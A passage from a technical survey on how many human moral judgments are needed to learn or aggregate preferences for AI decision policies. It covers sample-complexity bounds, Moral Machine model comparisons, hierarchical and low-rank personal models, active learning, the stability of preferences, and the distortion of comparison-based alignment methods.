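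The proof handles disagreement by splitting every dilemma into two artificial cases, one for people who prefer the first option and one for people who prefer the second. It weights each case by the share of people it represents. Each case has a single right answer, so a standard theorem about learning from labelled cases applies. A policy can't distinguish the two cases and must get one of them wrong, but the theorem covers policies with any error rate. The split leaves the VC dimension unchanged. The main drawback compared with learning from a perfect teacher is that the number of answers needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

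Qiu then considers majority vote, which picks the policy that agrees with the most answers in the sample. This is the same as Zhang and Conitzer's fewest-conflicts method. Under the bound above, the chosen policy's agreement rate in the population is at most 2ε below that of the best policy in the class, because sampling error can raise the chosen policy's agreement rate in the sample by up to ε and lower the best policy's by up to ε.

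For a linear rule on the Moral Machine's 22 features, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 400 × 22 × 9.08, or about 80,000 answers times *c*. Other calculations for the same ε and δ give very different totals:

| What the guarantee covers | Answers |
|---|---|
| One policy, written down before seeing the data (Hoeffding bound) | 738 |
| All 10²² linear rules whose 22 weights take ten levels each (Hoeffding bound) | 10,869 |
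| All linear rules on 22 features (Qiu's bound with *c* = 1) | 80,000 |
| All linear rules on 22 features (the original 1971 inequality by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, with its constants) | 880,000 |

Rounding the weights makes little difference in practice, yet it reduces the number of judgments guaranteed to be enough from 880,000 to under 11,000. Most of the difference therefore comes from the method of proof. Choosing among 10²² rules takes only about 15 times as many judgments as checking one rule.

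If every policy's estimated score is within 5 points of its true score, the chosen policy can still be up to 10 points worse than the best one. To keep that gap within 5 points, ε must be 0.025, and Qiu's formula then gives 344,000 times *c* judgments.

### Why practice needs fewer answers

These bounds must hold for every possible population and mix of dilemmas. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε² answers, which is about 10,000 here before constants. This happens when a population is almost evenly split on a set of dilemmas and the answers to one dilemma reveal nothing about the others. Real moral opinions are rarely like this. For example, most people would rather save a child than a cat, and that preference settles many dilemmas.

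The bounds also account for errors in policies that no method would choose, such as one that always prefers more deaths. And the dilemmas whose majority is hardest to identify have the least effect on average agreement. It takes about 150 random answers to identify the majority in a 60–40 split with 95% confidence, and about 15,000 in a 51–49 split. But choosing the 49% answer lowers agreement on that dilemma by only two percentage points.

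Learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the amount of training data, give a better idea of how many judgments are needed in practice. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared two kinds of model on 15.2 million Moral Machine answers about dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. The simple model had 22 weights: one for each of the 20 kinds of character, one for making the car swerve, and one for crossing illegally. The other was a neural network with over 3,000 adjustable parameters, which could combine the features in any way. Both predicted what people in general would choose, with no information about the individual. They were trained on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested on the remaining, unseen ones.

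| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the actual split on each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy possible for a model that doesn't know who is answering. Such a model can't do better than predicting the majority choice on each dilemma, which matched only about 80% of answers because people disagreed. The true limit is probably a little lower, because Agrawal and colleagues determined the majority choices from the same answers they used to measure accuracy.

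*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports a preliminary study of 12.5 million answers. The simple models performed very well on samples the size of a large laboratory experiment and barely improved with more data. The network performed badly on small samples and needed more than about 100,000 answers to beat them. If the network's VC dimension were no larger than its number of parameters, Qiu's formula with *c* = 1 would require about 20 million answers. The formula correctly predicts that the network needs more data than the simple models, but it overestimates the number the network needs by a factor of about 200.

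The network needed many answers to gain 1.2 percentage points over the simple model, but that small average difference conceals some large errors by the simple model. When the car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, 78% of respondents chose to save the woman. The network predicted 80%, while the simple model predicted 41% because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the woman's advantage over the cat. A policy built on the simple model would therefore kill the woman, despite agreeing well with respondents on average.

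More answers would not have corrected this mistake, because no choice of the 22 weights fits such cases without making the model worse at predicting others. Agrawal and colleagues corrected it by adding six features, including one that marks dilemmas between humans and animals. In the preliminary study, this raised the simple model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, compared with 77.4% for the network. A researcher who had thought of these features beforehand could have gained most of the network's advantage with less data than the network needed. But Agrawal and colleagues found them by looking at where the simple model and the network disagreed, which took millions of answers.

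### More than two options

When a dilemma has three or more options, each respondent ranks them, and so does the policy. A *scoring rule* measures how well the policy's ranking fits a respondent's, and the method picks the policy with the highest average score. For example, the score could be the number of Borda points that the respondent's ranking gives to the policy's top option.

For *K* dilemmas with *q* options each, and scores that stay within fixed limits, Qiu shows that the chosen policy scores within 2ε of the best one if

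*m* ≥ (*c*/ε²) · (*K* · *q* · ln *q* + ln(1/δ)).

The main term comes from counting policies. There are *q*! ways to rank *q* options, so *K* dilemmas allow (*q*!)^*K* possible policies, and the logarithm of that number is at most *K*·*q*·ln *q*. For 1,000 dilemmas with three options, ε = δ = 0.05 and *c* = 1, the formula gives 1.3 million rankings, or about 1,300 per dilemma. Doubling the number of dilemmas doubles the total, so this approach needs no fewer rankings than polling each dilemma separately.

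The formula requires so many answers because it doesn't account for any connection between dilemmas. Qiu's more general Theorem 2 uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the best-fitting policy in a class could match random coin tosses on the sampled dilemmas. If each policy's answers to some dilemmas limit its answers to others, the class can't match coin tosses as closely, and fewer answers are enough.

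### What the impossibility theorems add

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu proves that the conflict remains when a method sees only a sample. His version has three conditions, and the chance of violating each must shrink exponentially as the sample grows:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the method doesn't choose a policy that ranks B above A when the class contains an otherwise identical policy with A and B swapped.
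- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- Unless the population is exactly evenly split between A and B, the method settles on one order.

Arrow's no-dictator condition is met automatically, because the sampled answers are anonymous. In the proof, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each of which is unanimous. With enough answers, the method has to behave like a fixed voting rule with the blocs as its voters, so Arrow's theorem applies.

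This first theorem assumes that the class allows every combination of rankings. Theorem 4 covers limited classes. In a given dilemma, an arrow runs from option A to option B if, for every policy in the class that ranks B above A, the class also contains a policy that differs only in having those two options swapped. If the arrows form a loop through three or more options in any dilemma, no method meets adapted versions of the conditions. For any pattern of arrows without such a loop, Qiu constructs at least one class, with those arrows and possibly more, for which some method meets all the adapted conditions.

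Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants. If one burglar stole $5,000 and another stole $50,000, the jury can't fairly recommend a harsher outcome for the smaller theft. It can always make its recommendation for the burglar who stole less more lenient without breaking this constraint, but it can't always make it harsher, so the arrows for that defendant run in one direction. A defendant in an unrelated fraud case has no such constraint, so the arrows run in every direction and the impossibility result applies again.

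These theorems do not raise the number of answers needed, because the conditions would conflict even if everyone in the population answered every question. A large enough sample can still reliably identify the winner under a particular voting rule, such as Borda. But the Borda result for A and B can depend on a third option, C, however large the sample is. With only two options, no third option can affect the result, so the conditions no longer conflict.

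### When one person gives many answers

Qiu's bounds treat all answers as independent, as if each came from a newly drawn person. But surveys usually ask each person several questions, and someone who disagrees with a policy on one dilemma is more likely to disagree with it on the next. A second answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new.

Survey statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, which is the earlier correction for correlated voters applied to one person's answers. If each person gives ℓ answers, and any two answers by the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is

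1 + (ℓ − 1)ρ

times what it would be for the same number of independent answers. For a Moral Machine session of 13 dilemmas and ρ = 0.1, this is 2.2. Thirteen thousand answers from 1,000 people are then worth about 5,900 answers from 5,900 people.

The value of ρ depends on the policy. If people agree with a policy 70% of the time on average and ρ = 0.1, individual agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A policy that divides people into firm supporters and opponents has a higher ρ.

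At ρ = 0.1, a person who answers 13 dilemmas counts as 5.9 independent answers. Asking the same person 100 questions raises this only to 9.2, and the limit, 1/ρ, is again 10. As a rule of thumb, the 10,869 independent answers in the table above correspond to about 1,840 people with 13 answers each, which is a sixth as many people as collecting one answer per person but more than twice as many answers.

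The calculation assumes that people answer different random dilemmas. If everyone answers the same ones, having too few dilemmas can become the bigger problem. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a generalization guarantee for a full grid, in which every persona (a profile representing a kind of person) judges every prompt. The proof divides the grid into batches in which each persona and each prompt appears at most once. With 1,000 personas and 50 prompts, there are 50,000 answers, but each batch contains only 50, and the proof treats only the answers within a batch as independent. The guarantee is conservative, but 50 prompts are a small sample for predicting opinions about all other prompts.

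Hidden dependence between answers can do more damage. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The sampling error for 649 independent answers is unlikely to be much more than 5 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise. A single person or program submitting the same answer hundreds of times could have produced it. Both of their models had learned from the similar dilemmas, so they predicted 12% and 17% for this one, whereas an estimate from its own answers alone would have been 99.4%.

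### More dilemmas or more answers per dilemma?

The design effect also applies to answers about the same dilemma. Suppose the share of people who agree with a policy averages 70% and varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two answers to the same dilemma have a correlation of 0.19. With 10 answers per dilemma, the design effect is 2.7, so 50,000 answers about 5,000 dilemmas measure the policy's average agreement only as precisely as 18,400 answers about 18,400 different dilemmas. For this purpose, it is best to ask about each dilemma once.

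*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in studies where people rated documents. Rating *n* documents once each consistently gave more stable results than rating *n*/2 documents twice each.

Spreading labels over more prompts also seems to help in training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer one reply to another, using 50,000 labels. One version learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the other from 50,000 prompts with one label each. With Gemma-2-9B, the version with more prompts matched the majority 87.1% of the time, against 83.1% for the other, and its predicted shares were closer to the actual ones. This is weak evidence about people, because the labels came from another language model playing random personas. The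 two versions also used different training methods, so the variety of prompts may not explain the whole difference.

The best way to spend a budget may be different when the aim is to test a finished model. In Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, the task is to tell which of two AI models is closer to human opinion. The researchers fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings. One simulated model answered exactly as the population would, and the other mixed in 30% random noise. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could reliably tell the two apart, trying totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 ratings per item. The table gives that budget, followed by the number of ratings per item that worked best:

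| Ratings | Comparing majority verdicts | Comparing full splits of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensive text, raters in 21 countries | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

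*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends collecting more items to test whether a model agrees with the majority, and more ratings per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion. The paper adds that capturing the range often takes more than 10 ratings per item, while researchers usually collect one to five.

The second half of this advice needs some caution when applied to moral dilemmas. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight items. Eight were enough in the simulation because the worse model was worse in the same way on every item. A real policy can do well on most dilemmas and fail on one kind, as the model that would have killed the pregnant woman did, and eight dilemmas would probably miss that failure. The advice also depends on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals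 instead, the best number of ratings per item for comparing full splits was between one and eight in all five data sets.

These simulations also treated every rating as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real ratings. In the data on toxic comments, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the budget needed to compare majority verdicts from 500 to 2,500. If that fivefold increase is the design effect, 20 answers per person would imply ρ of about 0.2, twice the value assumed above. This estimate is rough because the study tried only a few widely spaced budgets, so the true factor could be anywhere between 2 and 10.

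Repeated answers to the same dilemma are still needed to measure how much people disagree. The 80.4% ceiling for the Moral Machine depends on them. If every respondent had answered a different dilemma, Agrawal and colleagues could still have trained both models, but they could not have seen how people split on any dilemma, or used those splits to work out how much of the remaining error was due to disagreement.

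## How many answers does it take to predict one person?

The models of Moral Machine answers in the previous section predict the same choice for everybody, so they can't match more than about 80% of answers. A voter model can do better because it accounts for who is answering, but in its simplest form it learns about each person only from that person's own answers.

### Fitting the weights

Noothigattu and colleagues fit each respondent's weights *w* by *maximum likelihood*, the standard name for choosing the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Suppose the person answered ℓ comparisons and chose *x*ⱼ over *z*ⱼ in comparison *j*, which under their model had a chance of Φ(*w*·(*x*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)). The model treats the answers as independent, so their joint probability is a product of ℓ chances, and its logarithm is

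log Φ(*w*·(*x*₁ − *z*₁)) + … + log Φ(*w*·(*x*ℓ − *z*ℓ)).

This function of *w* is concave, so it has no false peaks, and a program can start anywhere and climb to the top.

For example, suppose a survey always pairs a young patient with an otherwise identical old one, and a respondent picks the young patient 8 times out of 10. The best weight for youth satisfies Φ(*w*) = 0.8, which gives *w* = 0.84. If the respondent had picked the young patient all 10 times, there would be no best weight, because raising the weight would always make the answers slightly more probable.

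Something similar happens when a person gives fewer answers than the model has weights. In the Moral Machine, a person gives about 14 answers, and the model has 22 weights. Unless some of the dilemmas overlap in what they test, some set of weights will fit all 14 answers perfectly, whatever the answers were. Many other sets will fit just as well but predict different answers to the next dilemma. A common remedy is to penalize large weights, which makes the solution unique but assumes that whatever the questions didn't test doesn't matter to the person.

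Noothigattu and colleagues ran a simulation to see how accuracy grows with the number of answers. They created 20 artificial voters, each with their own true weights for ten features, and fitted a model to each voter's answers about random pairs. For new dilemmas with five options, they then compared the Borda winner under the true weights with the winner under the learned ones. The two winners matched in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

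These figures describe the group's choice. They don't measure how well the models predicted each voter, because errors about individual voters can cancel out in a group. The artificial voters were also easy to learn from, because their judgments really were weighted sums and, with the simulation's settings, only about 6% of their answers went against their own utilities. Thirty answers for ten weights is three per weight, while the Moral Machine has about 0.6. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million respondents would have chosen together.

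### A hundred answers from real people

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, fitted the same kind of model to people with a stake in how 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, chooses which organization receives each donation of surplus food. The nonprofit's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients, described by eight features such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Everyone answered 40 to 50 random questions in a one-hour session. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 to retrain their models.

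Noothigattu and colleagues sum up the outcome as roughly 90% accuracy, with many participants answering as many as 100 questions. That is true of about half the participants. Lee and colleagues report results for 14 people, each tested on 50 new comparisons. Seven of the models matched 90% to 94% of the person's answers, but the average was 83%, and the worst model managed 56%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. (With only 50 test questions, each person's figure is uncertain by roughly 7 to 14 points.)

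Eight other people left the project after the first session. Their models averaged 82% when tested on held-out parts of their 40 to 50 answers. So it isn't clear that the extra questions helped much, although the people and the tests were different.

Participants also wrote down scoring rules, giving points for each feature. These rules matched 78% of the test answers on average, a little less than the fitted models. But for the two volunteers whose fitted models did worst, at 56% and 68%, the handwritten rules matched 80% and 88%. For some people, asking for the rule may be more efficient than inferring it from dozens of choices. One man from a recipient organization preferred his handwritten rule, which matched 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that matched 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If he is right, a voter model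 shouldn't be judged by how accurately it predicts those answers.

### Learning from other people's answers

Few members of the public will answer 100 questions. The alternative is to use other people's answers to fill the gaps.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that people in the same group, such as a country, have weights that follow a normal distribution around the group's average. Their program estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. For a single weight, the result is approximately

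(τ² · own estimate + *v* · group average) / (τ² + *v*).

Here the "own estimate" is the weight estimated from the person's answers alone, *v* is the variance of the error in that estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true weights across the group. After a few answers, *v* is large and the result stays close to the group average. As the person answers more questions, *v* shrinks and the result moves toward their own estimate.

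The model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about an infant improves the estimate of both weights. Kim and colleagues further reduced the number of weights by describing characters through shared features such as "old", "female" and "doctor".

Researchers tested a hierarchical model on groups of 4 to 128 Moral Machine respondents, using each person's first eight answers for training and the other five for testing. The model's accuracy kept improving as the group grew. Adding people made no difference to models that treated each person separately, since those models don't use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model also outperformed models that gave everyone the same weights, so eight answers contain some usable information about the individual.

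Kim and colleagues suggest using response times to learn more from each answer. Their 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas that the model rated as close calls. A quick answer is therefore a sign that the person sees a large difference between the options, and a program could use this when fitting the weights. Websites can record response times without asking extra questions.

Recent work on personalizing language models shares information in a different way, through *low-rank* models. These assume that everybody's scoring function is a mixture of the same few basic functions:

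score(*x*) = *w*₁·*v*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ·*v*ₖ(*x*).

The basic functions *v* can be complicated, but a program learns them only once, from a large data set with many respondents. For each new person, it then has to estimate only the *k* mixing weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person.

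Freedman also simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries who differed in how much they cared about six moral concerns, including loyalty, equality and respect for authority. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models put 86% to 91% of new pairs in the right order, depending on the century. This is again about three answers per weight. But Freedman chose the six concerns by hand and supplied them to the program, so the simulation tests only the last step, fitting each person's weights, which takes few answers. Somebody still has to collect enough answers from enough people to find the right basic functions.

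### What pooling costs people with unusual views

A hierarchical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes predictions more accurate for typical people but less accurate for unusual ones. Suppose the average weight for youth in a group is 1, with a variance of 1. One respondent has a true weight of −1 and so favours older patients, and about one person in 44 is at least that far below the average. Suppose also that this respondent's few answers give exactly the right estimate, −1, but with an error variance of 4. The formula gives (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6, so the model wrongly predicts that the respondent favours the young.

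The error variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so this person has to answer more than four times as many questions before the model gets the direction right. With ten times as many, the estimated weight is −0.43, still less than half its true size. The problem barely lowers average accuracy because it affects so few people.

A low-rank model can only approximate a person whose view is not a mixture of its basic functions, however many questions the person answers. This could happen if a newcomer cares about a feature that nobody in the original data set cared about. The method Freedman builds on also requires the mixing weights to be positive or zero, so it can't represent someone who objects to what others value. Freedman removed that restriction.

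Researchers can also model groups instead of individuals. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) judged 13 comparisons per person too few for accurate individual models, so they fitted one Moral Machine model for each of 197 countries. This leaves people who disagree with most of their compatriots without a model of their own. Chandak and colleagues also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. On dilemmas selected for high disagreement, it chose the option with the most support among the country models 84% of the time. Pooling everyone's answers thus worked much like a majority vote between countries, with little sign of compromise.

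### Choosing the next question

Random questions are inefficient because many add little to what earlier answers have shown. If someone has repeatedly given the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, another question about years of life reveals little. *Active learning* uses the answers so far to pick the question that should be most informative. In the ideal case, each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten answers would identify one rule among 1,000. With random questions, it took about 100 answers to get within 10% of the correct rule, even with a perfect teacher.

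In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared two methods of choosing questions with asking them at random. The first method asks about the pair that the current model rates as closest to a tie. The second, a Bayesian method, tracks which sets of weights are still plausible and looks for a pair on which they give confident but conflicting predictions. It avoids pairs that every plausible set of weights rates as a toss-up, because the answer wouldn't help rule any of them out.

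Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, then checked the fitted models on 1,000 new comparisons.

| Simulated respondent | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Keeps the same weights throughout | More accurate |
| Changes weights partway, 5 features | Bayesian method often ahead again within 10 to 20 answers |
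| Changes weights after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Judges by if-then rules, while the program fits a weighted sum | Little or no advantage |
| Uses features that the survey leaves out | Advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
| Wavers when two options are close | Bayesian method still more accurate |
| Has slightly different weights at every question | Almost no advantage |

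If people change their minds during a survey, their outdated answers do more damage under active learning than with random questions, because they affect the choice of later questions as well as the fitted weights. Random questions remain a fair sample of the dilemmas. This matters for moral surveys because people often work out what they think while answering. Some participants in the food-donation project felt that they had applied their rules inconsistently in the first few questions. A survey could begin with practice questions and discard the answers, though this would add back some of the questions that active learning is meant to eliminate.

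Keswani and colleagues also cite evidence that when a model selects the questions, the answers are tied to that model. If a researcher later decides that a weighted sum was the wrong form, the answers may be less useful for fitting another kind of model.

### The same person on another day

No model can predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers about who should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order to make the repetition harder to notice. Nineteen people in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions to be included.

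On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less. On the four pairs that divided participants, they did so 10% to 14% of the time on average, though in the paper's abstract the range is 10% to 18%. Some people never changed an answer on these four pairs, while others split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six pairs.

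People seem to have changed their answers more because some pairs were close calls than because they were careless. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers, they found that people were less stable on pairs where those weights gave the two patients similar scores. In the second study, people also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for instance 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

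If a person gives their usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, even a perfect model of their usual answers will match only 86% of their responses to it. On easy questions, the limit is around 99%, and in a test split equally between the two, it would be about 92%. Boerstler and colleagues' models, fitted to as many as 600 answers per person, predicted participants' answers with an average accuracy of 91% in the first study and 89% in the second. The best food-donation models did as well with far fewer answers. The two tasks differ, but this suggests that collecting more than roughly 100 answers may improve accuracy little for many people.

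Asking the same hard question on several days helps reveal someone's settled view. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't help when someone is evenly divided. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent to a choice that matters to the patients.

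They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% agreement | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| An imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than they agreed with strangers, but this gap probably understates their consistency. Each model in the same-person comparison was fitted to only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of their sessions, and models fitted to less data disagree more by chance. In the last row, even a perfectly consistent person's models disagreed on more than 11% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency could come from having too few answers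 per session. The rest is enough to make a single session a poor basis for decisions about kidneys, and Boerstler and colleagues advise against basing such policies on surveys that people take only once.

### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

Consistent people can still be hard to model if they don't judge by adding up weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would choose between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature nonlinear importance. Some ignored most features to simplify the decision, and others gave each patient points for favourable attributes.

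Even a simple threshold can make a linear model predict wrongly. Suppose someone thinks a transplant should bring at least ten years of life but doesn't care about further years. A model with a single positive weight for years gained will wrongly predict that this person prefers a patient who gains 25 years to one who gains 20, other things being equal. As in the dilemma with the pregnant woman and the cat, an extra feature would fix this (here, "gains at least ten years"), but more answers would not. But each extra feature adds a weight to learn, and the earlier simulations needed at least three answers per weight to do reasonably well.

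With realistic numbers of answers, the simpler model may predict better even when it misdescribes how people reason. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees on their food-donation data, and the linear models were the most accurate. Those linear models used dozens of answers per person, so the result doesn't rule out that richer models would do better with several hundred.

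Keswani and colleagues argue that matching people's verdicts is not sufficient, because people expect a system to make moral decisions in a way they can accept. Their interviews also raise doubts about what the answers mean. Four of the 20 people changed an opinion during the conversation. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. A survey that offers only patient A or patient B records hesitant and firm choices the same way.

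## Is one answer from each of many people enough?

It depends on what the system should learn. If there is one correct rule, one answer each from enough people can be enough to find it, as Zhang and Conitzer proved. One answer each is also enough to estimate what share of a population agrees with a policy, which is how Qiu scores policies. In much of the research on training language models, the goal is instead to find the policy with the highest *average utility*, which depends on how strongly people prefer an option as well as on how many prefer it. In general, one answer each isn't enough to find that policy, no matter how many people answer.

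Suppose that 60% of a population prefer option A to option B by 0.5, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40% prefer B by 1. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each person compares the two options once, following the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. A's supporters then choose A 92.4% of the time and B's supporters choose A 0.7% of the time, so people choose A in 55.7% of comparisons overall. Asking more people only makes the estimate of this percentage more precise.

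The error comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep near a tie and almost flat far from one. At β = 5, a preference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 62%, while strengthening a preference from 0.9 to 1 raises that chance only from 98.9% to 99.3%. B's supporters care twice as much as A's, but their answers are only slightly more reliable.

A very different population would produce the same data:

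| Population | Comparisons won by A | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 0.5, 40% prefer B by 1 | 55.7% | B, by 0.1 |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.046 | 55.7% | A, by 0.046 |

Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the chance of choosing an option isn't a linear function of the difference in utility.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

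Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. They let the number of respondents grow without limit, so distortion excludes ordinary sampling error. In the example, if each person's less preferred option is worth 0 to them, A averages 0.3 and B averages 0.4, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33.

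They prove that if each person answers once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about β/2 when β is large. The proof hides one good option among many mediocre ones. For β = 5, suppose that 19.9% of people give a special option a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives the special option 0 and all others 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special option and the majority rejects it 62% of the time, which adds up to an even split. All other pairs split evenly too. The special option's average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of the others, but the answers contain no clue to which option it is.

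One voting rule, the *maximal lottery*, matches this bound exactly. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no option or other lottery would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B by one vote, B beat C by three and C beat A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Against A, it loses by one vote when it picks B and wins by seven when it picks C, so its average margin is zero. The same is true against B and C.

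Maximal lotteries reach the bound. By definition, a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the option that has the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, a lottery that wins this often can fall only a limited amount below that option in average utility.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries (the best possible) | Upper bound for Borda count |
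|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true distortion may be lower than the last column, but Gölz and colleagues prove that with three or more options it is always worse than that of maximal lotteries, and for large β it is at least about β. (The standard way of training language models on comparisons behaves much like Borda count, so these bounds apply to it too.)

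The guarantees get worse as people answer more reliably, because occasional "wrong" answers are the only sign of how strong a preference is. If people always chose the option they prefer, their answers would show which option that is but not how strongly they prefer it.

Language-model training usually requires the new model to stay close to an earlier one, called the reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β, while a training method based on maximal lotteries keeps its original bound. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 response by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the replies that people compared and the replies that the reference model tends to produce. Without a mismatch, the distortion of standard training (with a limit on the learned scores) is of order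 β, the best possible up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the loss stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, according to the paper's lay summary. These results make standard training look much better, but the lower bound of about β/2 still holds.

### What a second answer adds

In the population with the hidden special option, a second answer from each person would help. Someone who has chosen the special option once is more likely to belong to the minority, and so to choose it again. If each person compared the special option with two others, 31% would choose it both times, whereas only 25% would choose an ordinary option both times when comparing it with two other ordinary ones.

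The lower bound therefore no longer covers every method when people answer twice or more. It still covers Borda count, maximal lotteries and any other rule that gives an option at most an equal share of the probability if that option loses all its head-to-head votes. To do better, a method must keep track of which answers came from the same person, and it must sometimes give more than an equal share to an option that loses all its head-to-head votes.

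*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many answers per person are enough to rank language models, without assuming anything about how preferences vary between people. Each sampled person makes the same comparison on the same task ℓ times. The difficulty depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, which is 0.1 in the example with A and B.

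A naive method estimates each person's strength of preference from how often they choose A, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over people. This limit biases the average. If someone's true preference is 1, the method keeps estimates that are too low but cuts those that are too high back to 1, so the errors no longer cancel out. With ℓ repeats per person, the bias can be of order 1/√ℓ, and adding people doesn't reduce it. Bringing it below Δ can therefore require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per person.

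Ten repeats per person would not be enough in the example. The naive method would estimate an average of 0.96 for B's supporters instead of 1. It would estimate 0.66 for A's supporters instead of 0.5, because 45% of them would choose A all ten times and so appear to have the strongest possible preference. The estimated averages would still wrongly favour A, by 0.6 × 0.66 − 0.4 × 0.96, or about 0.01.

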